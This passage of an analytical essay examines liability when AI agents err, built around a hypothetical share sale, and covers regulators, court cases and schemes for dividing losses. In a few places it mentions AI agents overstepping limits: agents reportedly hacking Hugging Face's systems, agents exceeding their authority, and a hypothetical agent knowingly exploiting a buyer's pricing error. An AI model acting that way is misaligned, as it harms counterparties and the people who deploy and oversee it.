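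A missing escalation route could easily have mattered in the share sale. If a trader had noticed a fortnight earlier that the research agent sometimes confused shares with lots, but had nobody in particular to tell, the head of trading might never have found out. The head of trading could then truthfully say they did not know, but the FCA could reply that they should have set up a way of hearing about the problem.

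The FCA also counts it as good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their own areas, seeking information and expertise where they need it. A head of trading does not have to be an engineer, but not understanding the software is a poor defence if they never asked anyone who did. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, who may be different people. The FCA is also likely to expect more as firms give their models more autonomy.

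The publication creates no new requirements, and the FCA describes its examples as illustrative, so it offers limited help to a manager who wants to know what would count as enough. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for more in January 2026, when it called for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance expected from senior managers for harm caused through AI, according to Freshfields. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight", Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*. "Seek appropriate expertise" is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify whether the head of trading should test the research agent on 50 documents or 5,000, or whether quarterly testing is frequent enough.

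A fixed number of required tests would soon become a minimum that firms met and then stopped thinking about, and it would suit neither a small adviser nor a large bank. But without a fixed number, managers may learn what was reasonable only when the FCA decides a case against one of them.

In a speech on the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In the share sale, such a framework might let an investigator establish which agent sent the order, who had given it that power, which person answered for it, and whether the trades stayed within the agent's limits. The framework's rules are still to come.

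Legal 500 reports that she also confirmed that the existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If the portfolio manager had noticed the extra zeros and refused the order, the fund would have lost nothing, but the incident might still have been significant enough to report. A manager who receives such reports has a chance to fix the fault before it causes a loss, and will find it much harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

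### The American and European counterparts

US rules tend to make a named person responsible for a particular duty, while the British regime makes that person responsible for a whole area of the business. The clearest example is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Among other things, these brokers must have controls that reject orders above appropriate size or price limits, and they must review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify annually that the controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place.

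Having to sign the certificate gives the chief executive a reason to ask difficult questions first. But signing can become a formality, and the SEC found the certification at the trading firm Knight Capital defective after its large trading loss in 2012. In the share sale, the asset manager is not a broker, so the certificate would come from its broker. The broker's chief executive would be vouching for limits the broker had set for a client able to trade hundreds of millions of dollars. Those limits might not stop a $200 million order, and the broker could not know that the fund had meant to sell only $2 million.

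FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each broker to maintain a supervisory system, with written procedures and a registered principal (a manager who has passed a qualifying examination) responsible for each type of business. Below that level, Rule 1220 requires anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares to register as a securities trader, which involves passing an examination. Whoever supervises that work day to day must also register. When FINRA proposed the requirement in 2016, it explained that a broker using a purchased algorithm without significantly changing it would have to register the person who monitors its performance.

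The rule comes close to naming a person for each agent, but it covers only automated systems that generate or route orders, and not those that merely pass on complete orders. If a broker ran the three agents, the rule would plainly cover the executing agent, which splits orders into slices, and probably the sizing agent, which drafts them. The research agent only produces text about documents, so the broker might not have to register anyone for it, even though the error began with that agent. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns about agents exceeding their authority and notes that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace.

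The European Union has moved towards the British model for banks. An amended banking directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, requires banks to keep a statement of each senior manager's role and duties and a map of how those duties fit together. For algorithmic trading, an EU standard in force since 2018 requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. This person is similar to an approver, but approves the algorithm rather than its orders.

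### Who appears in a transaction report

The EU and the UK also require investment firms to tell regulators which person or algorithm within the firm was responsible for each investment decision, and which was responsible for executing it. A 2017 EU standard, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, sets out the contents of these transaction reports. This information goes in fields 57 and 59 of the original standard, though the FCA proposed in November 2025 to cut the number of fields in the UK version.

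Suppose the shares trade on a UK market, and the asset manager runs the fund under a mandate that brings it within the reporting rules. It would file a report for each completed trade, and the main entries would look like this:

| Field | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Seller | The fund |
| Decision maker for the seller | The asset manager |
| Investment decision within the firm | The portfolio manager's personal identifier |
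| Execution within the firm | A code for the executing agent |
| Quantity and price | The shares sold in that trade, and their price |

The reports would be accurate. A regulator could add them up, see that the fund had sold 600,000 shares, and find out which portfolio manager to call. But the reports would not show that the fund had meant to sell 40,000, that the portfolio manager had clicked approve on an agent's draft, or that the head of trading was accountable for the system. The research agent and the sizing agent would not appear in them.

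Each of the two fields holds one entry. When several people share an investment decision, or when a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. Two firms with identical agents could therefore file different reports, one naming the portfolio manager and the other the sizing agent.

The limitation is more serious when nobody approves the individual order. If the research agent and the sizing agent decided between them what to sell, the firm would probably report the sizing agent, because it produced the order. That report would direct the investigator to the agent that did its arithmetic correctly, and the investigator would have to ask the firm where the number came from.

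An algorithm's identifier also may not show that an agent's behaviour has changed. The standard requires a unique identifier for each set of program code or trading strategy, which works for an ordinary trading program because it changes when somebody rewrites it. If the developer updates the language model underneath an agent, the asset manager's own software may stay the same, and it is unclear whether the firm should assign a new identifier. Reports from before and after the update could show the same identifier for agents that behave quite differently.

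Regulators use these reports mainly to detect market abuse, so it would be unfair to expect the reports to give a full account of an accident. But a head of trading who relied on them as the record of what the agents did would have very little to show the FCA.

### Reasonable steps for the head of trading

The FCA would start with what happened before deployment. A competent head of trading would probably have asked how the research agent was likely to fail, and had somebody test it on documents that gave quantities in shares, lots and thousands. Because the agent came from an outside supplier, they should also have asked the supplier to warn them of updates, and had the tests repeated after each one. If the supplier refused, they could still have required a second check before the agent's figures reached an order.

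They did not need to foresee this exact error. Any dealing desk knows that an order can be far too large for many reasons, including a typing mistake. If the fund rarely sold more than 100,000 shares of one company in a day, a rule that held any order above 250,000 for a second person to review would have caught the order for 4,000,000, whatever had caused it. So would a check against an intended quantity that the portfolio manager had entered before the agents began. Failing to predict that an agent would confuse shares with lots is forgivable, but having no control that compared the size of the order with anything would be much harder to defend.

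The approval screen was also the head of trading's responsibility, even if a software team had designed it. The head of trading could have tried the screen themselves, or asked a colleague to approve ten orders on it, one of them deliberately wrong. They should have known how many orders each approver handled each day, and added staff or slowed the agents when the number grew too large.

Once the agents were running, the head of trading needed regular reports on them. A weekly note could have covered orders refused, quantities corrected and any difference between what portfolio managers intended and what the agents drafted. If no orders were refused in three months, the agents might be excellent or the approvers might have stopped reading, and a careful manager would find out which. Somebody also had to watch for a falling price during a sale and have the authority to cancel the sale without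 asking first.

The head of trading would need evidence for all this, preferably written at the time. It could include the test results, the reasons for each limit, the name of the deputy who supervised the agents, and a note of what they did when something went wrong. Such a file can't excuse a bad decision, but without it even a careful manager may struggle to answer the FCA's case.

Suppose the file shows a tested system, a sensible size limit and a well-staffed desk, and that the limit failed because of a fault no test had revealed. The FCA would be unlikely to prove its case, though the head of trading would still have to explain the loss to the board. The head of trading would be in a far worse position if they had bought the agents after a sales demonstration and cut the second reviewer to save a salary, and worse still if they had left the agents running after a trader reported a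 misread unit a month earlier.

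## The view that the deploying organisation should bear the loss

If the head of trading took every reasonable step, the FCA has no case against them, but the fund is still $840,000 short. On this view, the asset manager, as the deployer, should make up the loss from its own money, whether or not anyone there did anything wrong.

The asset manager chose the three agents and gave one of them a trading key. It saves on salaries when the agents work well, and if the fund's investors had to bear the losses from the agents' mistakes, the manager would keep the savings without carrying the risk. It can buy insurance and spread the cost of a rare mistake over all its business. The investors also know who the manager is, but they have probably never heard of the company that supplied the research agent.

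Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, also spares the investors from having to reconstruct what happened between the agents. To prove carelessness, they might need system logs, proprietary code and training data, which an ordinary consumer will never see, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* points out. Even a full reconstruction might not settle who is liable. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that a policy brief from the ACM, a professional body for computing, found no case law on which party in the chain is responsible when an agent causes harm. Under strict liability, the investors would only have to show that the firm's agents sold shares the fund had not meant to sell, and how much that cost.

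### What employers already pay for

Employers already pay for many mistakes that they did nothing to cause. If a clerk at the asset manager carelessly typed two extra zeros, the firm would normally be liable, even if it had hired, trained and supervised the clerk well. The victim has to show that the clerk was careless in the course of their work, but doesn't have to show that the employer was careless too.

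Agency law does something similar for contracts. A trader authorised to sell shares for a fund binds the fund to any sale within that authority. The fund can also be bound by a sale outside it if the buyer reasonably believed the trader was allowed to make it. The buyer doesn't have to check whether the trader read the instructions correctly.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. This makes little difference for contracts, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can bind its user to a deal that no person reviewed. But it does deprive the deploying organisation of a defence. An employer can sometimes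 escape liability because an employee was acting for their own purposes, and an organisation can't argue this about a tool, which has no purposes of its own.

The difference matters much more for negligence. The clerk owed a duty of care and broke it, so the employer was liable for the clerk's wrong. A research agent owes nobody a duty, so in law it cannot be negligent, however badly it misreads a document. The investors would have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. A firm that replaced its clerks with agents might therefore owe less for the same number of mistakes.

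That is perhaps the best argument for this view. Lawmakers could close the gap by treating an agent's mistake as if an employee had made it, and asking whether a competent clerk would have misread the document. This works well enough when the document plainly gives the quantity in shares, but badly when an agent fails in a way no person would, or does in a second what a person could not do in a day. Strict liability avoids the comparison, but it makes the firm pay even for mistakes a careful clerk would have made.

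### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a company blaming its software began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*, Air Canada refused the claim because it did not allow retroactive applications, and Moffatt asked for C$880. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

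Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

The ruling gives the deployer view less support than it might seem to, because the tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for every mistake its chatbot might make. Lerners breaks that finding into five parts: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the information was wrong, the airline was negligent in giving it, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The airline was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company can't defend itself by blaming the software, but the tribunal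 did not have to decide what a company would owe if its chatbot gave a wrong answer despite thorough testing.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a private law mailing list, describes it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

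### Trades at 250 times the market price

In 2020 Singapore's highest court decided a much larger dispute. It began with a chain of programs, each reacting to what another had done or failed to do. Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) gives the sequence:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but overlooked a change that one of its own programs needed. That program read prices on other exchanges and placed standing offers to buy and sell. Quoine accounted for about 98% of such trading on its exchange, so when the program stopped placing new offers to trade Ether for Bitcoin, the existing ones gradually ran out.
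2. By 19 April very few offers were left. Quoine's lending software used them to value the positions of two customers who had borrowed Ether, concluded that the customers might be unable to repay, and bought Ether on their behalf at the best price available.
3. B2C2, a trading firm, had software that normally worked out its prices from other offers on the exchange. With too few to go on, it used a preset price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

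In 13 trades the two customers bought about 309 Ether for 3,093 Bitcoin. At the market rate they would have paid about 12.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible". When B2C2 sued, Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that nothing in the contract gave Quoine the right to cancel without B2C2's consent, and held it liable for breach.

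Quoine, whose oversight had started the trouble, was therefore liable to B2C2, which is roughly the result the deployer view would recommend. But the court reached this result by interpreting a contract and did not consider who ought to pay for a faulty system. If Quoine had left the trades alone, the loss would have fallen first on the two customers, even though Quoine's software had placed their orders. Quoine's terms also disclaimed responsibility for customers' losses from using the exchange. Treating a trade as final protects the counterparty but doesn't determine who on the losing side should pay.

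### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that a court can undo a contract if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew of the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

The court therefore examined the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed almost all of its software. The software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so what it did on 19 April followed from choices Boonen had already made. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered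 only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, but the Court of Appeal extended the period until each contract was formed.

Boonen had added the preset price so that the software would keep running when it had no other prices. The trial judge accepted that he never thought there was a real possibility of anyone trading at it. The defence failed, and the trades stood. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges, including the Chief Justice, agreed on this. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

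It is hard to say whose knowledge would matter for an agent built on a language model. The developer trained the model but has never heard of the trade. An engineer at the trading firm wrote a page of instructions, and a manager set a mandate. None of them chose the price that the agent would ask in an empty market. As The Business Times notes, looking at the programmer's intention worked in Quoine because the program did exactly what it was programmed to do. A court that asked the same question about an agent would often find that nobody had the relevant knowledge, and the trade would stand.

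Suppose a trading firm's AI agent sees a bid at 250 times the market price, records in its working notes that the buyer has probably made an error, and sells anyway. If a human trader had written that note, the law would normally treat the firm as knowing what the trader knew. Because software is not a legal agent, the note might not count as the firm's knowledge, and the firm could keep a profit it would have lost if a person had made the trade. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by treating what the agent records as the deployer's knowledge, though courts would then have to decide how far to trust such notes.

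The Court of Appeal's longer period helps when a supervisor sees the first few trades come in at an absurd price and lets the agent carry on, because the firm can then hardly claim that it didn't know about the later ones.

None of this would help the asset manager undo its share sale, because the buyers paid about $49 for shares that had recently traded at $50 and would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

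### What trading platforms tell their customers

US platforms that offer agent trading to the public do nearly the opposite of what this view recommends. Finder, a consumer finance site, compared the public disclosures of Robinhood and four competitors in an article that Boston 25 News carried. All five leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. Robinhood says more than 150,000 customers have opened agentic trading accounts since May 2026, according to Mondaq.

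| Service | Who bears a mistaken trade | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | The customer, for all trades by the agent. Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit connected agents | A separately funded account, a notification for each trade, and the option to disconnect at any time |
| Public Agents | The customer, who alone must judge whether a strategy is suitable and check the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
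| SoFi, through Composer | The customer, who makes the ultimate decision on every trade | The customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer, who takes full responsibility | A separate sub-account with limits on capital, permitted assets and trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | The customer, although the service is a registered adviser with a duty to act in their interest | The customer approves every action |
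| Webull MCP Server, which links a customer's own agent to Webull | The customer, who alone must verify orders and monitor positions | The disclosures describe no separate account, and the agent connects to the main one |

Investor protection does not cover losses from an agent's mistaken trade. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers when a US brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing, up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or claims about bad advice. If an agent misreads "sell 50 shares" and sells 500, the broker is still solvent and the proceeds are in the account, so the customer has no SIPC claim.

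The law can override a platform's terms. US securities law voids any clause that waives compliance with it, so a broker that failed to apply the order limits the SEC requires could not use its customer agreement to excuse the breach. But those limits may be far higher than any trade a small investor would make by mistake. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker's obligations still apply when a third party's AI places the trade. Finder found no report of a public reply.

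### Whether a retail customer is a deployer

A customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is a deployer in the plain sense, because they have put it to work and given it authority. But most of the reasons for making an asset manager pay don't apply to them. They probably can't test the agent on 50 documents, and they have no other accounts to spread a loss over. The asset manager should pay partly because its investors had no say in the choice of agents, whereas the retail customer who lost the money also chose the agent.

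Platforms also differ in whether they supply the agent. When customers connect an agent they obtained elsewhere, as Robinhood and Webull allow, the platform resembles an exchange that receives an order and cannot tell whether anyone intended it. When the platform supplies the agent, as with Coinbase Advisor, its position is much like Air Canada's with its chatbot. It chose the model, wrote the instructions and can test the product, so it is hard to see why it should owe nothing when the product places a trade the customer did not ask for.

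Dividing the loss according to the customer's mandate might be fairer. According to Mondaq, people now influence agents that manage employees' shares at an earlier stage, through the mandate, the data and the limits. Suppose a customer puts $5,000 in a separate account and caps each trade at $500. If the agent spends $500 on the wrong company, the customer has lost an amount they agreed to put at risk. If the platform lets through an order for $5,000, the platform should pay, because the customer relied on a limit the platform had offered to enforce.

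An individual can also be a deployer. On 22 February 2026 an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 according to the bot. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", an instruction that did not limit what it could do. Someone who builds an agent, funds it and gives it control of a wallet has little ground for asking anyone else to cover the loss.

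### The American bill and the British statement

On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face's systems. The bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking. Operators would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

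Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bill is narrower. Liability depends on recklessness or missing safeguards, so an operator whose agent caused damage despite every precaution would probably not be liable. The bill would also not help the fund, because the executing agent had permission to trade and did not break into anything. It was not yet law on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright was discussing what would happen if it passed.

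The UK's regulators have relied on existing law. On 30 October 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications, published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual users. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement covers how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these agents. The regulators hold that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). On 16 November they sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of firms that launch such agents.

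In the same month, the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by AI agents and what liabilities they might take on by doing so, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A bank may therefore have to answer for how it responds to an agent that someone else deployed.

The statement confirms that a deployer cannot blame its agent for breaking the law, but it does not create strict liability. A firm that must take reasonable care must still do so when it uses an agent, but if it did, a customer may still go uncompensated. The regulators also asked businesses to think about who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. In a later DRCF report on consumers and AI, respondents generally favoured sharing responsibility among the companies involved, with a simple way for consumers to complain. Strict liability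 for the deployer could give consumers that simple way, and the companies could divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

### Paying for defects the firm could not detect

The main objection is that firms would pay for faults they had no way of finding. The asset manager did not train the model and may not have access to the research agent's code. If an update changed how the agent read one kind of table, even good tests might miss the change. Making the firm pay anyway seems harsh, particularly if the supplier knew about the fault.

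The Business Times adds that strict liability could weaken the incentive to test, because a company that tested thoroughly would face the same exposure as one that shipped a half-finished product. This is true of a single accident, but the careful company should have fewer accidents. Suppose an untested research agent causes an $840,000 loss in one year out of ten, and $30,000 of testing a year reduces that to one year in fifty. The firm's average annual loss falls from $84,000 to $16,800, a saving of more than twice what the testing costs. The incentive disappears, however, if an insurer covers every loss and charges careful and careless firms the same premium.

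Strict liability also avoids a problem with the senior manager view, which is that nobody knows how much testing is reasonable. A court would not have to decide whether the firm should have tested on 50 documents or 5,000. The firm would decide how much to test, and would pay for the loss if it tested too little.

Supporters of this view reply to the main objection that the deployer need not bear the final loss, because it can compensate the victim first and then recover the money from its suppliers under its contracts with them. Unlike the fund's investors, the deployer can negotiate those contracts before anything goes wrong, asking for test results, notice of updates, access to logs and a promise to cover losses from defects.

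How well this works depends on the deployer's bargaining power. One large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. A small asset manager that wants the product will probably have to accept that. Large buyers can sometimes set their own terms. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reports that many now ban their suppliers from using agentic AI. These bans show that some buyers can get suppliers to accept demanding conditions, although a firm buying an agent would need different ones. Where the deployer can't negotiate such conditions, a law giving it a claim against the developer might be fairer than leaving the matter to contract.

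### Who pays for the share sale

The fund's contract with the asset manager would usually make the manager liable only for negligence, wilful default or fraud. The fund could argue that the manager was negligent to let a $200 million order go out on one click, and it might well win, but it would first have to find out how the agents worked and what the approval screen showed. Under strict liability, it could claim its loss without investigating either.

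It could probably also ask for the $40,000 it lost on the shares it did want to sell, because the oversized order had most likely pushed their price down. The firm would then pay $880,000 in total.

The firm would then turn to its suppliers. If the licence for the research agent costs $60,000 a year and limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the firm could recover at most $60,000 from that supplier. The sizing agent's supplier would say its product multiplied correctly, and the firm has no contract with the developer of the language model. That leaves the firm with a loss of $820,000, less whatever its insurance covers.

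The firm could have asked for a liability limit of $1 million before it signed. A supplier earning $60,000 a year would probably have refused or charged far more. The firm would then have learned that it would be paying for the agent's mistakes itself, while it could still choose another product or a lower order limit.

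## The view that responsibility should follow control along the chain

After compensating the fund, the asset manager could recover at most $60,000 from the company whose research agent misread the unit. Supporters of this fourth view think that is too little. They would hold each party responsible for the part of the chain it controlled, so the research agent's supplier would pay a share of the loss based on how easily it could have prevented the error.

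The main argument for this view is about incentives. Suppose the supplier sells the same research agent to 40 asset managers and could fix the way it reads units for a one-time payment of $100,000. If deployers always bear the loss, each of the 40 has a reason to spend $30,000 a year on testing. Together they spend $1.2 million a year looking for faults, including one that only the supplier can remove. The supplier saves $100,000 by leaving it in. It may lose customers after a large public loss, but not after a misreading that nobody traces to its product.

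Likewise, if the supplier always paid, the firm would have less reason to limit the size of its orders. A good rule has to keep both careful. People have proposed several rules for when one agent hands its output to another.

### Whoever accepts an output answers for acting on it

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places responsibility on the receiver of an output. He relies on Promise Theory, a way of modelling systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." A sender can offer an output but cannot make the receiver act on it, so the receiver answers for accepting it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.

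He applies it to each step of an agent's work. The language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, and the agent software around the model is responsible for acting on the reply, however inappropriate it is. If a tool returns a false result, the agent should have rejected it. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service.

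In the share sale, the sizing agent accepted a figure of 40,000 lots, and the executing agent accepted an order for 4,000,000 shares. The firm runs both agents, so it would bear the loss, much as it would under the deployer view. The rule is easy to apply because the receiver can usually be identified without difficulty and could have refused. Burgess also points out that a receiver can protect itself by taking the same service from several providers. The firm could have run a second research agent and held the order if the two disagreed.

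But accepting an output is a real choice only if the receiver can check it, and the executing agent never had the document. Burgess allows for some of this by keeping providers responsible for serious bugs and for not doing their best to deliver what they promised. He also thinks negligent policies on either side could shift the blame.

These exceptions could decide most cases. A supplier that advertised accurate extraction of quantities from financial documents arguably broke a promise, but it probably didn't if it advertised the same software as producing summaries that may contain errors. Burgess himself expects investigators will rarely find a single culprit and will usually have to settle on a compromise.

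### The supplier of a defective output answers

Under the opposite rule, the research agent's supplier owes the firm the whole $840,000, because the figure its agent passed on was already wrong.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind develop a version of this view for long chains. Their paper proposes a design for delegation between agents and reports no experiments. In their design, liability follows the contracts. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, then A holds B liable for the whole task, including C's part, and B recovers what it can from C. B must check C's work before using it and send A signed evidence of the check.

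In the share sale, this would let the firm claim everything from the sizing agent's supplier if that supplier had hired the research agent itself, because it should have checked the figures it was buying. But the firm bought the two products separately and connected them, so the supplier can reply that it never chose the research agent.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that the contractor deposit a bond before it starts. The customer then has a fixed period to dispute the result, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles any dispute the software cannot. This arrangement would suit a translation better than a share sale. A bond equal to the research agent's $60,000 annual fee would cover about 7% of the $840,000 loss, and a supplier of that size probably couldn't deposit the full amount.

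The requirement that the customer be able to verify each result looks more useful here. If nobody can check a task's result, the agent should break the task into smaller ones until somebody can. The research agent might have to return the quantity with the sentence it came from. The sizing agent could then compare the two before multiplying by 100.

Holding the supplier liable for the whole loss is a problem because the supplier does not know what its customers will do with its output. The misreading cost $840,000 here because the firm let the figure determine a $200 million order. In a research note, the same misreading would have wasted a few minutes of an analyst's time. A supplier with unlimited liability would have to charge every customer for the risks of the most reckless one, or forbid its customers to use the agent for trading.

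### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues also propose liability firebreaks for chains so long that no user could reasonably inspect every agent. A firebreak is a point, fixed in advance by contract, at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything done by the agents it has delegated to, or halt and ask the person at the top of the chain for fresh authority. If the agent takes on liability, the user has somebody to claim from. They recommend stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as financial trades and database deletions.

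Suppose the portfolio manager gives the sale to the executing agent. The executing agent asks the sizing agent for an order, and the sizing agent asks the research agent for the figures. A firebreak could come just before the executing agent releases the order. Taking on liability here means the company behind the agent promises to pay. If one order in 10,000 went as badly as this one, that promise would cost an average of $84 an order, before adding administrative costs or profit.

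In the share sale, the firm itself runs the executing agent, so its promise to pay would add little to the deployer view. A firebreak changes more at the boundary between two companies. If an outside broker supplied the executing agent, the broker would have to decide before release whether to insure a $200 million sale based on a figure it could not check, and it would probably ask the firm about the figure first.

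Asking the portfolio manager again does not guarantee a better answer, because the manager had already approved 4,000,000 shares and might do so again on the same screen. The second request would need to include information the first one lacked, such as the quantity the manager originally meant to sell.

The two options work best together. A supplier could accept liability for orders up to $100,000 and have its agent ask for authority above that. Both sides would then know before the sale who would pay for what. Suppliers may not sign such terms, since many now try to exclude liability altogether.

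### Four causes and an equal share of the loss

The rules for handovers mostly determine which party pays first. The firm and its suppliers must still decide how much of the loss each should finally bear, and they could divide it by cause. In the share sale, the loss required four failures: the unit error, the missing size check in the sizing agent, the missing limit on orders, and the approval.

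The Shapley value, from the branch of mathematics called game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. Imagine adding the four failures one at a time. Each bears whatever extra loss appears when it joins the ones already there. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible sequence. Here no loss appears until all four failures are present, so the last one to join bears everything. There are 24 possible sequences, and each failure comes last in six of them. Each therefore bears

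6/24 × $840,000 = $210,000.

This treats the four equally because they are equal as causes, but it leaves out what anyone knew. The research agent's supplier would owe $210,000 whether it had spent a month ignoring complaints about misread units or nobody in the industry had ever seen such an error. The portfolio manager would personally owe the same amount whether the screen had shown the quantity in large red figures or left it out.

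The answer also depends on how someone chooses to describe the events. The unit error could count as two failures, one by the language model that misread the document and one by the research agent's software that didn't check the result. Each of the five failures would then bear $168,000, and the share for the unit error would rise from $210,000 to $336,000 for the same accident.

### What each party could have foreseen and prevented

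Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, agree that causal contribution is not enough. They measure a party's contribution as

(probability of the harm as events happened) − (probability of the harm with that party's relevant decisions neutralised).

For each of the four failures in the share sale, this is 1 − 0 = 1. They then multiply the result by one if a reasonably informed party in that role should have foreseen the harm, and by zero if not. Because the test depends on what the party should have known, a supplier cannot avoid responsibility by failing to test its product. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, certification or compensation schemes.

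The formula removes parties who could not have foreseen the loss, but it doesn't determine how to divide responsibility among the rest. If all four parties should have foreseen the loss, the paper's conditions would allow assigning 25% to each and nothing to institutions, or 10% to each and 60% to institutions. The yes-or-no test also treats a party that could have prevented the loss by changing one setting the same as a party that would have needed a year of research.

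The law can help with part of this. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group of lawyers explains that negligence generally requires the type of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the way it came about. A company might never imagine that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it should expect that the agent could lose money. Similarly, the research agent's supplier did not have to predict that shares would be confused with lots, only that wrong figures could cost a trading customer money.

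The group generally thought that a party falls short when it has too few safeguards in the area it controls. Applied to the share sale, that might lead to a division like this one:

| Failure | Who controlled it | What they could have foreseen and done | Equal shares | By control and foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit error | The research agent's supplier | Misread units are a predictable fault in a product that extracts figures, and it could have tested for them. It did not know how large the fund's orders were. | $210,000 | $252,000 (30%) |
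| Missing size check | The sizing agent's supplier | It could have offered a comparison with the intended sale, but only the firm could provide the intended quantity. | $210,000 | $42,000 (5%) |
| Missing limit | The firm | Any dealing desk should expect an oversized order sooner or later, and a limit costs almost nothing to set. | $210,000 | $546,000 (65%), including its employee's mistake |
| Approval | The portfolio manager | They knew the intended quantity, but may not have seen the quantity in the order. | $210,000 | Nothing personally, though they have to explain the click |

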